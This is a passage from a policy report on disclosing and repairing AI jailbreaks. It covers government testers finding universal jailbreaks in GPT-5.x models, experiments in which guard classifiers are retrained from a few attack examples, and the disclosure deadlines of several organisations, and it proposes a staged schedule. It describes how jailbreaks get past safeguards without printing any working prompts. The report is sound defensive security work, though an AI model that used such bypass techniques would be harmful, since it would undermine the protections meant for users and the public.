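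According to OpenAI, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks by the end, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off bans for the testers, but a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. This result is useful even though the flaw remains open. The protection depends on the developer noticing the flags and on the attacker being unable to open new accounts easily.

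Later models had the same problem. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, according to a summary by the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

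These cases are not a fair sample. Companies have more reason to publicise a one-day repair than a failed one, and most of the dates come from the developer or from a finder with something to sell. The chemical weapons jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI has no known repair time, because he never heard whether anyone had looked at it.

### Can developers fix jailbreaks quickly?

Google says it has no jailbreak bounty because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, saying that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

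*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that match this reply. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, chose six known jailbreak strategies and three models: GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, one Llama and one Mistral. Each model had a guard, which is a classifier for prompts. The researchers gave their defences as little as one successful example of each strategy.

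One example is too little to train on, so for each strategy another language model wrote about 1,000 imitations that used the same trick to ask for different harmful things. The researchers call this step *jailbreak proliferation*. In the most successful defence, they trained the guard on these imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts. They then adjusted its threshold, the score above which it blocks a prompt, so that it refused about as many harmless prompts in the training data as before.

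The researchers tested the guard on new prompts that used the same strategies and on altered versions it had not been trained on, such as a message in a different code. With one example per strategy, the trained guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for the altered versions. Without the imitations, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

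Peng and colleagues also tried four other defences. One used a language model to write text-matching patterns for each known attack. It did well against the original strategies after one example, but much worse than the trained guard against altered versions. Another showed the guard the five most similar known attacks each time it judged a prompt. A third trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts, and the fourth added a protective reminder to the user's prompt. All four, like the trained guard, reduced successful attacks, so a developer can use them as stopgaps while it trains a better guard.

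The check on harmless requests was weaker. The trained guard refused only slightly more of them, but they came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations that its creators had already filtered for inappropriate content. The collection probably contains few questions from virologists or security engineers, the people most likely to be wrongly blocked. Peng and colleagues also point out that the guard was trained on prompts from the same collection, which may have made its refusal rate look better.

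Later studies support the main finding for other kinds of model and guard. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested detectors for models that read both images and text. The detectors failed on jailbreaks spread over several messages until they were trained on examples, but training on just five to ten greatly improved their performance. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) needed between 2 and 38 small training updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, with a median of 2. More complex attacks took longer, and the guard often levelled off at a lower success rate against them.

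None of this shows that the repair will last. The altered attacks in the Peng experiments were fixed in advance, while a real attacker can keep changing a prompt until it works. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found that a guard that almost always stopped a fixed attack failed in about one in three episodes once the attacker adapted. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, but that testers still broke every system.

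Google is therefore right that making a model resist all jailbreaks is long-term work, but that doesn't justify leaving a reported jailbreak open or not having a proper reporting channel. Even a method that can block a class of attacks from one example needs somebody to report that example. Peng and colleagues list bug bounties and responsible disclosure among the ways to find jailbreaks soon enough.

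The fast method is also less useful when one answer can do great harm. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response works best when each failure is minor or when an attacker needs many exchanges, because the developer then has time to notice and respond. If a single conversation could supply the missing step for a biological weapon, a repair the next day may come too late. Even if they can retrain a guard quickly, developers of such models need strong safeguards before release and should restrict who can ask the riskiest questions.

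### Repairing open-weight models

The Llama and Mistral models in those experiments are open-weight, so someone who downloads them can leave the guard out. The guard protects only people who use a service that runs it. Limiting an interface, restricting accounts and withdrawing the service have the same weakness, because they work only when the developer controls the computer that runs the model.

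The developer can still publish corrected weights, mark the old version as unsafe and ask hosting sites to stop offering it. Legitimate users then have a reason to switch, but attackers benefit from keeping the old copy. Many copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed in use after its removal from Hugging Face. Anyone with the new weights might also be able to reverse the correction, as with unlearning.

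Versions of the model that other people have fine-tuned have to be repaired separately. Their maintainers would lose their own changes if they copied in the corrected weights, so they have to repeat the corrective training or start again from the new release. The developer can help by publishing the training method and a test that shows whether a version is still vulnerable. It should leave effective jailbreak prompts out of that material, because they would still work on every old copy, but it could share them privately with maintainers who need them.

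Companies that host the model for customers are the most useful to reach, since each can protect many users at once by installing the new weights or putting an updated guard in front of the old ones. But if anyone can download the guard, attackers can test prompts against it on their own machines without triggering the moderation flags that made OpenAI's system harder to attack. A hosting company could reduce this risk by adding private checks.

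When old copies of a model will remain in circulation, some of the repair has to happen outside the model. If a jailbreak helps attackers exploit a particular program, patching that program protects people no matter which copy the attacker uses. Governments and companies can also warn likely victims or tighten checks on dangerous materials. For the next model, the developer can start with filtered training data.

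A developer of an open-weight model also needs a different standard for when a repair is complete. It can report how many known hosting sites have removed the old version, how many services have installed the new one, and which popular fine-tuned versions still fail the test for the flaw. These counts leave out private copies, so the developer can't truthfully report that the flaw is fixed everywhere.

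## Setting the public deadline and deciding what to publish

Some flaws are never completely repaired, so a developer that waits for a complete repair before telling the public may never tell them. A public deadline prevents this by allowing the finder to publish once it passes, whether or not the flaw has been repaired. If the deadline is too late, other people may find the flaw while its possible victims know nothing about it, but if it's too early, the finder may give attackers a method that still works.

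### The deadlines now in use

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown bugs in other companies' products, did much to make 90 days the norm for ordinary software. It changed its policy in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote that the old timeline was "clearly insufficient" now that AI helps attackers find and exploit bugs. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* describes the new rule in detail. The team publishes a set number of days after reporting a bug, and will shorten that period in two steps. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a quicker change. The table compares both policies with those of OpenAI and HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems.

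| Organisation | Public deadline | Reasons for more time | Reasons for less time | Technical details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | Rare exceptions, such as some hardware bugs | 7 days if attackers are using the bug; sooner if others have published it or the vendor asks | At the deadline |
| Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress; an agreed timetable if the fix is unavoidably slow | 7 days if attackers are using the bug | Usually 30 days after a patch |
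| OpenAI | None | Open-ended by default | Attacks, an unresponsive or careless recipient, a legal duty, or the public interest | No set date |
| HiddenLayer | 60 days | 30 days in special circumstances | 45 days if the vendor doesn't respond; sooner for attacks or likely severe harm | No separate date |

OpenAI's policy now differs from the others in leaving the disclosure timeline open-ended. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains this by predicting that OpenAI's models will find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. Project Zero and Anthropic also expect AI to find more bugs, but they conclude that everyone should hurry, because somebody else's AI will find the same ones. OpenAI wrote its policy more than a year before Project Zero and Anthropic changed theirs, and said then that it expected to revise its procedures substantially.

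HiddenLayer starts its 60-day clock when it discovers a vulnerability or receives a report of one, so any delay in telling the developer leaves the developer less time before the deadline. Starting the clock when the developer receives a usable report is fairer, and both sides can check that date.

Project Zero's most useful change for AI is that the publication date no longer depends on when the bug is fixed. Under the *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a patch on day 83, the details stayed secret until day 113 so that users had 30 days to install it. Now the details would be published on day 90. Silvanovich argues that attackers can work out the bug from the patch almost immediately, so the extra month gave users a false sense of secrecy. The team was also tired of arguing about what counts as a fix, and Help Net Security reports that the team and a vendor often needed several exchanges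 to agree on the status of one bug. Agreement would be much harder to reach for a model, since a repair might block 95 of 100 variants of a jailbreak and there is no rule for deciding whether that is enough.

The two policies also treat severity differently. Project Zero ignores it because severity affects only what a bug does to users, not how likely attackers are to find it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. That is true, but expected harm depends on both, so it makes sense to set shorter deadlines for the worst bugs. It is hard to decide which bugs those are, however. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will generally defer to the maintainer when they disagree about severity, so from January a maintainer could gain 15 days by rating a bug medium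 instead of high. AI developers, who already grade reports about their own models, would be tempted to do the same, and a single deadline for all serious flaws removes that temptation.

### Whether software deadlines suit models

The Project Zero, Anthropic and OpenAI policies mainly govern bugs that these organisations find in other people's software. HiddenLayer specialises in AI, but it also wrote its policy with software vendors in mind. Infosecurity Magazine points out that Anthropic's new deadlines generally don't cover bugs that outsiders report to Anthropic. Someone who jailbreaks Claude can't cite those deadlines to demand a fix within 30 days. HiddenLayer openly treats the two cases differently, giving vendors 60 days but asking people who find vulnerabilities in HiddenLayer's own systems for at least 90 days' notice.

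Applying these deadlines to model flaws therefore needs justification, and only the rediscovery part of the argument for software deadlines also applies to models. Keeping a flaw secret achieves little if somebody else is likely to find it soon. That likelihood depends on how many people are looking and how hard the flaw is to find. Many people try to jailbreak chatbots, and they don't need special equipment.

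The reasoning about patches applies less well to hosted models, because they have no public patch for users to install or attackers to study. Open-weight models are more like software, because attackers can compare the old and new weights.

The biggest difference from software is that reading a jailbreak for weapons instructions doesn't help anyone protect themselves. But the public can still pressure a developer that has missed a deadline without seeing the prompt. The deadline for a dangerous model flaw can therefore be as short as for software if the disclosure on that date covers only the flaw's existence, severity and repair status. The working method should have a separate, later date.

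### How often other people find the same flaw

Anthropic says that rediscovery is increasing, but neither it nor Project Zero's announcement gives a rate. The public evidence consists of a few cases and counts.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a bug that let anyone buy from an online store without paying. Security researcher Himanshu Anand reported it in April 2026, and the company told him he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. An employee said that waves of nearly identical reports usually arrive within days after somebody uses an AI tool to find a flaw. Anand asks how many others found the bug without reporting it.

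*Expanding Transparency*, Google's announcement about its bug bounty, gives a broader count. The company says it receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. The total number of reports has probably grown too, so a given bug isn't necessarily 15 times more likely to have a second finder. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found that maintainers had patched 18 of the bugs in Anthropic's public ledger before Anthropic reported them. Some of those patches may have followed an independent discovery of the bug, while others may have been ordinary code changes that happened to remove it.

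In a few cases, different people have independently found the same or similar attacks on AI models. Two teams worked out how to measure GPT-3.5's hidden width and published in the same month. Other people found, by chance, the trick that made ChatGPT recite training data, and they did so before OpenAI received the researchers' report. In September 2025, a researcher at MATS noticed that a prompt written for a safety project also worked, with small changes, as a universal jailbreak. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two or three hours, and confirming that it worked on three of four leading models took about three days. The hacker Pliny the Liberator independently used similar techniques to build a jailbreak that worked on GPT-5.2.

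These cases suggest that rediscovering a model flaw can take weeks or months, but they aren't a fair sample. People write about flaws that two groups found, and they can't know that a flaw had only one finder.

### What broke the Dirty Frag embargo

In late April 2026, the team Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of nearly any Linux machine. An AI scan lasting about an hour had found it. Around the same time, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found two related flaws, known as Dirty Frag, that gave an attacker the same power. He agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors so they could prepare their patches together before he published on May 12.

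The embargo on the Linux kernel vulnerabilities lasted only hours. According to The Decoder, none of the distributions had a patch ready when the details came out, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* describes the rush to fix them.

The Decoder blames the broken embargo on people who had independently discovered the same class of flaw, which would make Dirty Frag an example of rediscovery. But SiCk (2026), one of the people who published an exploit, says in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that the exploit came from the fix, which a Linux developer had already put in a public code repository. Another researcher remarked publicly that the change looked like Copy Fail. SiCk read the fix, worked out how to attack the flaw it repaired, and posted the result on May 7 without knowing about the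 embargo. Tok (2026), in *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability*, also says that an unrelated third party broke the embargo, which fits both accounts.

SiCk's message covers only one exploit, so somebody else may well have found Dirty Frag independently. But anyone can look up when the public fix appeared, which makes SiCk's account easier to check than The Decoder's. The case is better evidence that attackers can read patches quickly than that they rediscover bugs quickly. Anand's own test supports the same conclusion. He used a language model to turn a set of patches for React, a popular web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes.

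The equivalent mistake with a flaw that transfers between models would be for one developer to release corrected open weights, or a paper about its new safeguard, while the other affected models were still unprotected. Developers need to agree on when to release such weights and papers, as well as when to publish the advisory.

### A formula for rediscovery

Suppose that it takes T days on average for somebody else to find a flaw, and that the chance of this happening on any one day never changes. The probability that somebody has found it by day t is

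P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where e is about 2.718 and e^(−t/T) is the probability that nobody has found it yet. The table uses three invented values of T.

| Average time to rediscovery | By day 7 | By day 30 | By day 60 | By day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 4% | 15% | 28% | 39% |
| 90 days | 7% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| 30 days | 21% | 63% | 86% | 95% |

The formula assumes that nobody else knew about the flaw on the day of the report. It counts any rediscovery, including one by an honest researcher who reports the flaw, so the chance that an attacker finds it is lower than the formula's result. It also leaves out the risk of leaks, which grows with the number of recipients.

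The assumption of a constant rate is the most doubtful. A new AI model or a hint on social media could suddenly make rediscovery much more likely. In Anand's case, ten other people reported the bug in about 42 days, or roughly one every four days. It would be a mistake to set T to 4 for every flaw, which would make rediscovery within a month almost certain, because those reports probably came in waves and Anand chose the example for being extreme.

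Even with invented numbers, the formula is useful for comparing deadlines. Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery before publication from 39% to 15% if T is 180, and from 95% to 63% if T is 30. If rediscovery is that fast, even a 30-day deadline is too slow to protect anyone by itself. A temporary block within the first week matters more, because the chance of rediscovery by day seven is only 21%.

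A shorter deadline also has to make the developer work faster, or it doesn't reduce the danger. If the repair would take 90 days regardless, publishing the method on day 30 gives everyone a jailbreak that perhaps a few people would have found. A 95% chance that somebody knows about a jailbreak is much less dangerous than thousands of people having a copy.

### Whether short deadlines exhaust the people doing repairs

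The most serious objection is that maintainers can't keep up. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that they are "just going to burn out and give up". The same article cites VulnCheck's count of 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

Silvanovich replied that volunteers had taken less than 30 days to fix each bug Project Zero reported to them in 2026, except for one that took 31. Anthropic's figures are much less encouraging. By November 2, 2026, the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed others without Anthropic noticing. Even so, The Decoder had reported months earlier that several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

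Both sets of figures can be right. Project Zero files only bugs with a demonstrated effect on security, while Anthropic sent 3,225 of its findings straight to maintainers with a warning that some might be false. A project that can fix one well-documented bug in a month may not be able to fix 20. The number and quality of the reports may matter more than the length of the deadline. Anthropic promises to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch.

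The vendors that Project Zero consulted also said a harsh deadline could make them fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more severe ones, and that some vendors might stop trying if they couldn't meet it. The first problem seems just as likely in AI. A developer with a public deadline for an embarrassing but mild jailbreak could neglect a dangerous one that a government tester had reported privately. The coordinator can allow for this by asking the developer what other vulnerabilities it still has to fix, although the coordinator would have to take the developer's word for much of the answer.

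The burnout argument applies less to the companies behind the leading chatbots, which have paid staff and can change a hosted model themselves. It still applies to the small teams that fine-tune open-weight models and give them away. A coordinator could give these teams a test for the flaw and a tested repair, as Anthropic includes a candidate patch with many of its reports.

A deadline won't put much pressure on anyone if the finder doesn't enforce it. About three weeks after Anthropic launched its dashboard of findings, VulnCheck counted ten that had passed the 90-day deadline but were still secret, with 168 more due in the following month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity bugs were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been kind to the maintainers, but it showed them that the first deadline wasn't firm. A finder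 would do better to set a longer deadline and keep to it.

### A hypothetical schedule

Suppose the coding tool jailbreak described earlier also works on hosted models from two other companies. Developer A built the model in the coding tool, B is another large company, and C is a small one. The finder reports the jailbreak on Monday, March 1, 2027. The table also covers a second invented flaw, in which one developer's model recites private phone numbers that only retraining will remove. None of the dates in the table comes from an existing standard.

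| Step | Jailbreak affecting three developers | Data flaw that needs retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Report | March 1: A and a coordinator receive it | March 1: the developer and a coordinator receive it |
| Acknowledge | March 3: A replies, and the coordinator contacts B and C | March 3 |
| Reproduce | March 5: all three | March 10: after a search of the training data |
| Contain | March 8: all three switch on temporary blocks | March 12: the developer filters phone numbers and limits the feature that exposes them |
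| Announce that the flaw exists | March 10 | March 15 |
| Repair | March 29: retrained classifiers | August 30: retrained model |
| Test for variants | April 7 | September 20 |
| Confirm with the finder | April 12 | September 27 |
| Public deadline | April 15 | April 15, with the repair unfinished |
| Publish the method in general terms | May 17 | October 27 |

The public deadline is 45 days after the report in both cases. This falls between the 30 days that Anthropic will give for severe software bugs and the 60 that Project Zero will give in March 2027. One large developer could probably repair a classifier in 30 days, but three companies have to test against each other's variants, and C may need help. The 45 days start for everyone with the first report. If they started separately for each company, the last to hear could delay the other two.

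The temporary blocks should go live at about the same time, so that new refusals on one model don't tip off attackers about the others. If C can't be ready by March 8, A and B have to decide whether waiting for C is more dangerous than tipping off attackers. For a severe jailbreak, waiting a day may be reasonable, but waiting a week probably isn't, because the formula gives up to a 21% chance of rediscovery by day 7.

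The data flaw has the same public deadline because people whose phone numbers are in the model have an interest in knowing, and because the developer could otherwise use retraining as an excuse to say nothing until autumn. But the temporary measures must work for far longer. If T is 180 days, somebody else has a 69% chance of finding the extraction method by September 27. The developer should plan for people who know the method to try to get past the filter, and should turn the feature off completely if the filter fails. Meanwhile, it can publish a short progress note each month with the date of the last successful test.

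If the model were open-weight, the August and September dates would apply only to the new version. Publishing the method could harm people whose details are in the old copies no matter how long the finder waited, so the finder might have to withhold it permanently.

### Grounds for more time

Existing policies give more time to developers that can show progress. Anthropic may add 14 days if a maintainer is engaged and getting closer to a fix. HiddenLayer may add 30 days, for example when a vendor has kept in touch and is about to release a patch. In the invented schedule, a developer could get one extension of 14 days if it names the unfinished step, gives a new date and shows that its temporary block still works. It shouldn't get an extension because of a product launch or because the timing would be bad for publicity. The coordinator should decide whether to grant the extension, since the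 finder may be impatient to publish and the developer may be happy to wait.

An extension should delay only what needs more time. Suppose A and B finish their repairs on schedule but C doesn't. In the April 15 notice, the coordinator can still list all three companies as affected and say that repairs continue, without identifying C as the one that is behind. This withholds information customers would want, but it avoids directing attackers to C during the two-week extension. The coordinator should publish the method only after C has finished, and should name C once the extension runs out.

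Some flaws need much longer. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that software updates could only partly address. Fixes that require retraining a model also justify extra months, but the extension should cover only the repair. HiddenLayer's policy sensibly requires the maintainer to publish an advisory with whatever measures might reduce the harm if a fix isn't likely in time.

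### Grounds for publishing early

Active attacks are the clearest reason to move faster. Project Zero and Anthropic both shorten the deadline to seven days when attackers are using a bug. Seven days is a long time for a hosted model, since the developer can often switch off a feature within hours. If A sees the jailbreak in its logs on March 4, it should tell the coordinator that day so that B and C can check their logs, and all three should block the jailbreak with whatever crude measures they have. The coordinator can warn likely victims immediately and publish a general notice within the seven days. Any legal reporting deadline applies separately.

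The response to a leak should depend on what leaked. If somebody reveals only that a jailbreak exists, the coordinator can bring forward the first notice and leave the rest of the schedule alone. If the prompt itself is online, the coordinator should send the text to all three developers and publish the severity and affected models the same day. It shouldn't link to the prompt, because an official copy of a dangerous jailbreak would confirm that it works and help it spread. By contrast, Project Zero may publish its own details of a software bug once others have published theirs, which helps defenders who lack a good explanation of the bug.

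The schedule also needs a step for developers that don't reply, or they could gain time by ignoring their email. From January, Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, down from 30. HiddenLayer also treats a vendor as unresponsive after 15 days, and then publishes on day 45 instead of day 60. In the schedule above, if C hasn't replied by March 16, the coordinator could approach the cloud companies that host C's model, since they may be able to filter the attack. The April 15 notice would then name C as unresponsive.

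The notice still wouldn't include the jailbreak. Releasing the method automatically would endanger C's users and anyone else the jailbreak might harm, while C could recover by fixing it the next day. But if the method is withheld, the secrecy might never end, which is the main complaint about bounty agreements. Every 90 days, the coordinator could ask an independent expert whether the method is still too dangerous to publish, then publish the answer and the reason for it. This is slower than Project Zero's approach and depends on the expert's judgement, but somebody would at least have to justify the secrecy.

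### What to publish at each date

Staged disclosure works only if everyone knows what each stage contains. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic said it aimed to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was first, but would generally publish full technical details 45 days after the patch. The 90 days have since become 30 or 45, and the 45 days have become 30. VulnCheck complained that the two statements seem to contradict each other. They are compatible if "details" in the first means a short description, but the policy doesn't make that clear. The table divides the information for the invented jailbreak more explicitly.

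| Date | What comes out | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | The flaw's existence, the affected companies and products, the report date and the public deadline | The kind of harm, the method and the affected versions |
| April 15 | Severity, affected versions, temporary measures, repair status and test results | The method and any working prompt |
| May 17 | The method in general terms, and the full timeline | Working prompts, harmful outputs and test questions |
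| After every affected model has retired | The remaining evidence, except for anything still dangerous, illegal or personal | Weapons instructions, abuse images and private data |

The first stage copies Project Zero. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team publishes the vendor's name, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a bug. These details help attackers very little if the product is large. They might help more in AI if the coordinator discloses that one jailbreak works on three companies' models, because attackers would then know to look for something the models have in common. The coordinator could instead publish three separate notices a few days apart. It should also wait until the temporary blocks are working, which is why the notice comes out on March 10 and not March 3.

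Until Anthropic reports a bug to the maintainer, its public ledger shows even less, only a date and a cryptographic commitment. Anthropic adds the discovery date, status and severity once the maintainer has the report, and names the project only when the disclosure window closes. Readers can then check that the finding matches the original commitment. The date shown with the commitment is less reliable, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the commitment first appeared. A coordinator that published the commitments itself would avoid that problem.

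The ledger shows severity well before the public deadline. This causes little trouble when the list contains thousands of findings in unnamed projects, but it could be a mistake for a jailbreak in a named product. Announcing that a popular chatbot has an unfixed critical flaw would encourage people to look for it, so the severity can be withheld until April 15.

By then the developers should also have test results to publish. A could state that its new classifier blocked 95 of 100 new attack variants and wrongly blocked 10 of 10,000 harmless requests. That would be more honest than calling the vulnerability "fixed" when some attacks still get through. The developers should keep the exact variants private, along with any pattern in the five that succeeded.

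The researcher who found the universal jailbreak in September 2025 had no schedule to follow when deciding how much of the method to reveal. They began reporting it privately that month, wherever they could find a channel, and published an account at least nine months later. The account covered tests of 23 models from seven companies on 179 harmful requests. The researcher published the success rates and the general kinds of technique, but withheld the prompt and how its parts fitted together. They identified the most important parts only by number. Developers and government AI security institutes could ask for a more detailed private report.

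This is close to what the May 17 stage would release, and it seems a reasonable balance after such a long wait. Every technique in the prompt was already public, but a skilled attacker might still work out a similar combination, and the researcher admitted being unsure how much detail was safe. The results also identified models that were still vulnerable, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 26 of the 29 requests about cyberattacks when its reasoning mode was off. That information helps customers choose a safer model but also shows attackers which models are weaker. FAR.AI had already published similar comparisons, so the added risk is smaller.

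The account also shows why developers need to publish repair status themselves. Newer Grok models resisted the jailbreak much better than Grok 4 had, but the researcher couldn't tell whether SpaceXAI had fixed this flaw or improved its safeguards generally, which the company could have clarified in one sentence.

Google will automatically publish reports that its main bug bounty receives from December 1, 2026 if they earn at least $10,000. It will wait until at least 30 days after the fix and 7 days after telling the researcher about the reward. Researchers can stay anonymous and suggest edits, and Google will remove private information. Reports from special events that may involve unreleased products are exempt.

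Under this rule, Google makes the most valuable reports public 30 days after the fix, whereas invitation-only jailbreak bounties keep even resolved findings secret unless the company agrees to release them. But bugs that Google never fixes stay unpublished, so the rule puts no pressure on the company to fix them quickly. Google is also unlikely to publish any jailbreaks under the rule, because its bounties don't reward them. A developer that pays for jailbreaks could adopt the same default but remove working prompts and harmful outputs before publication, and release the flaw's severity and repair status at the public deadline even if the flaw is still open.
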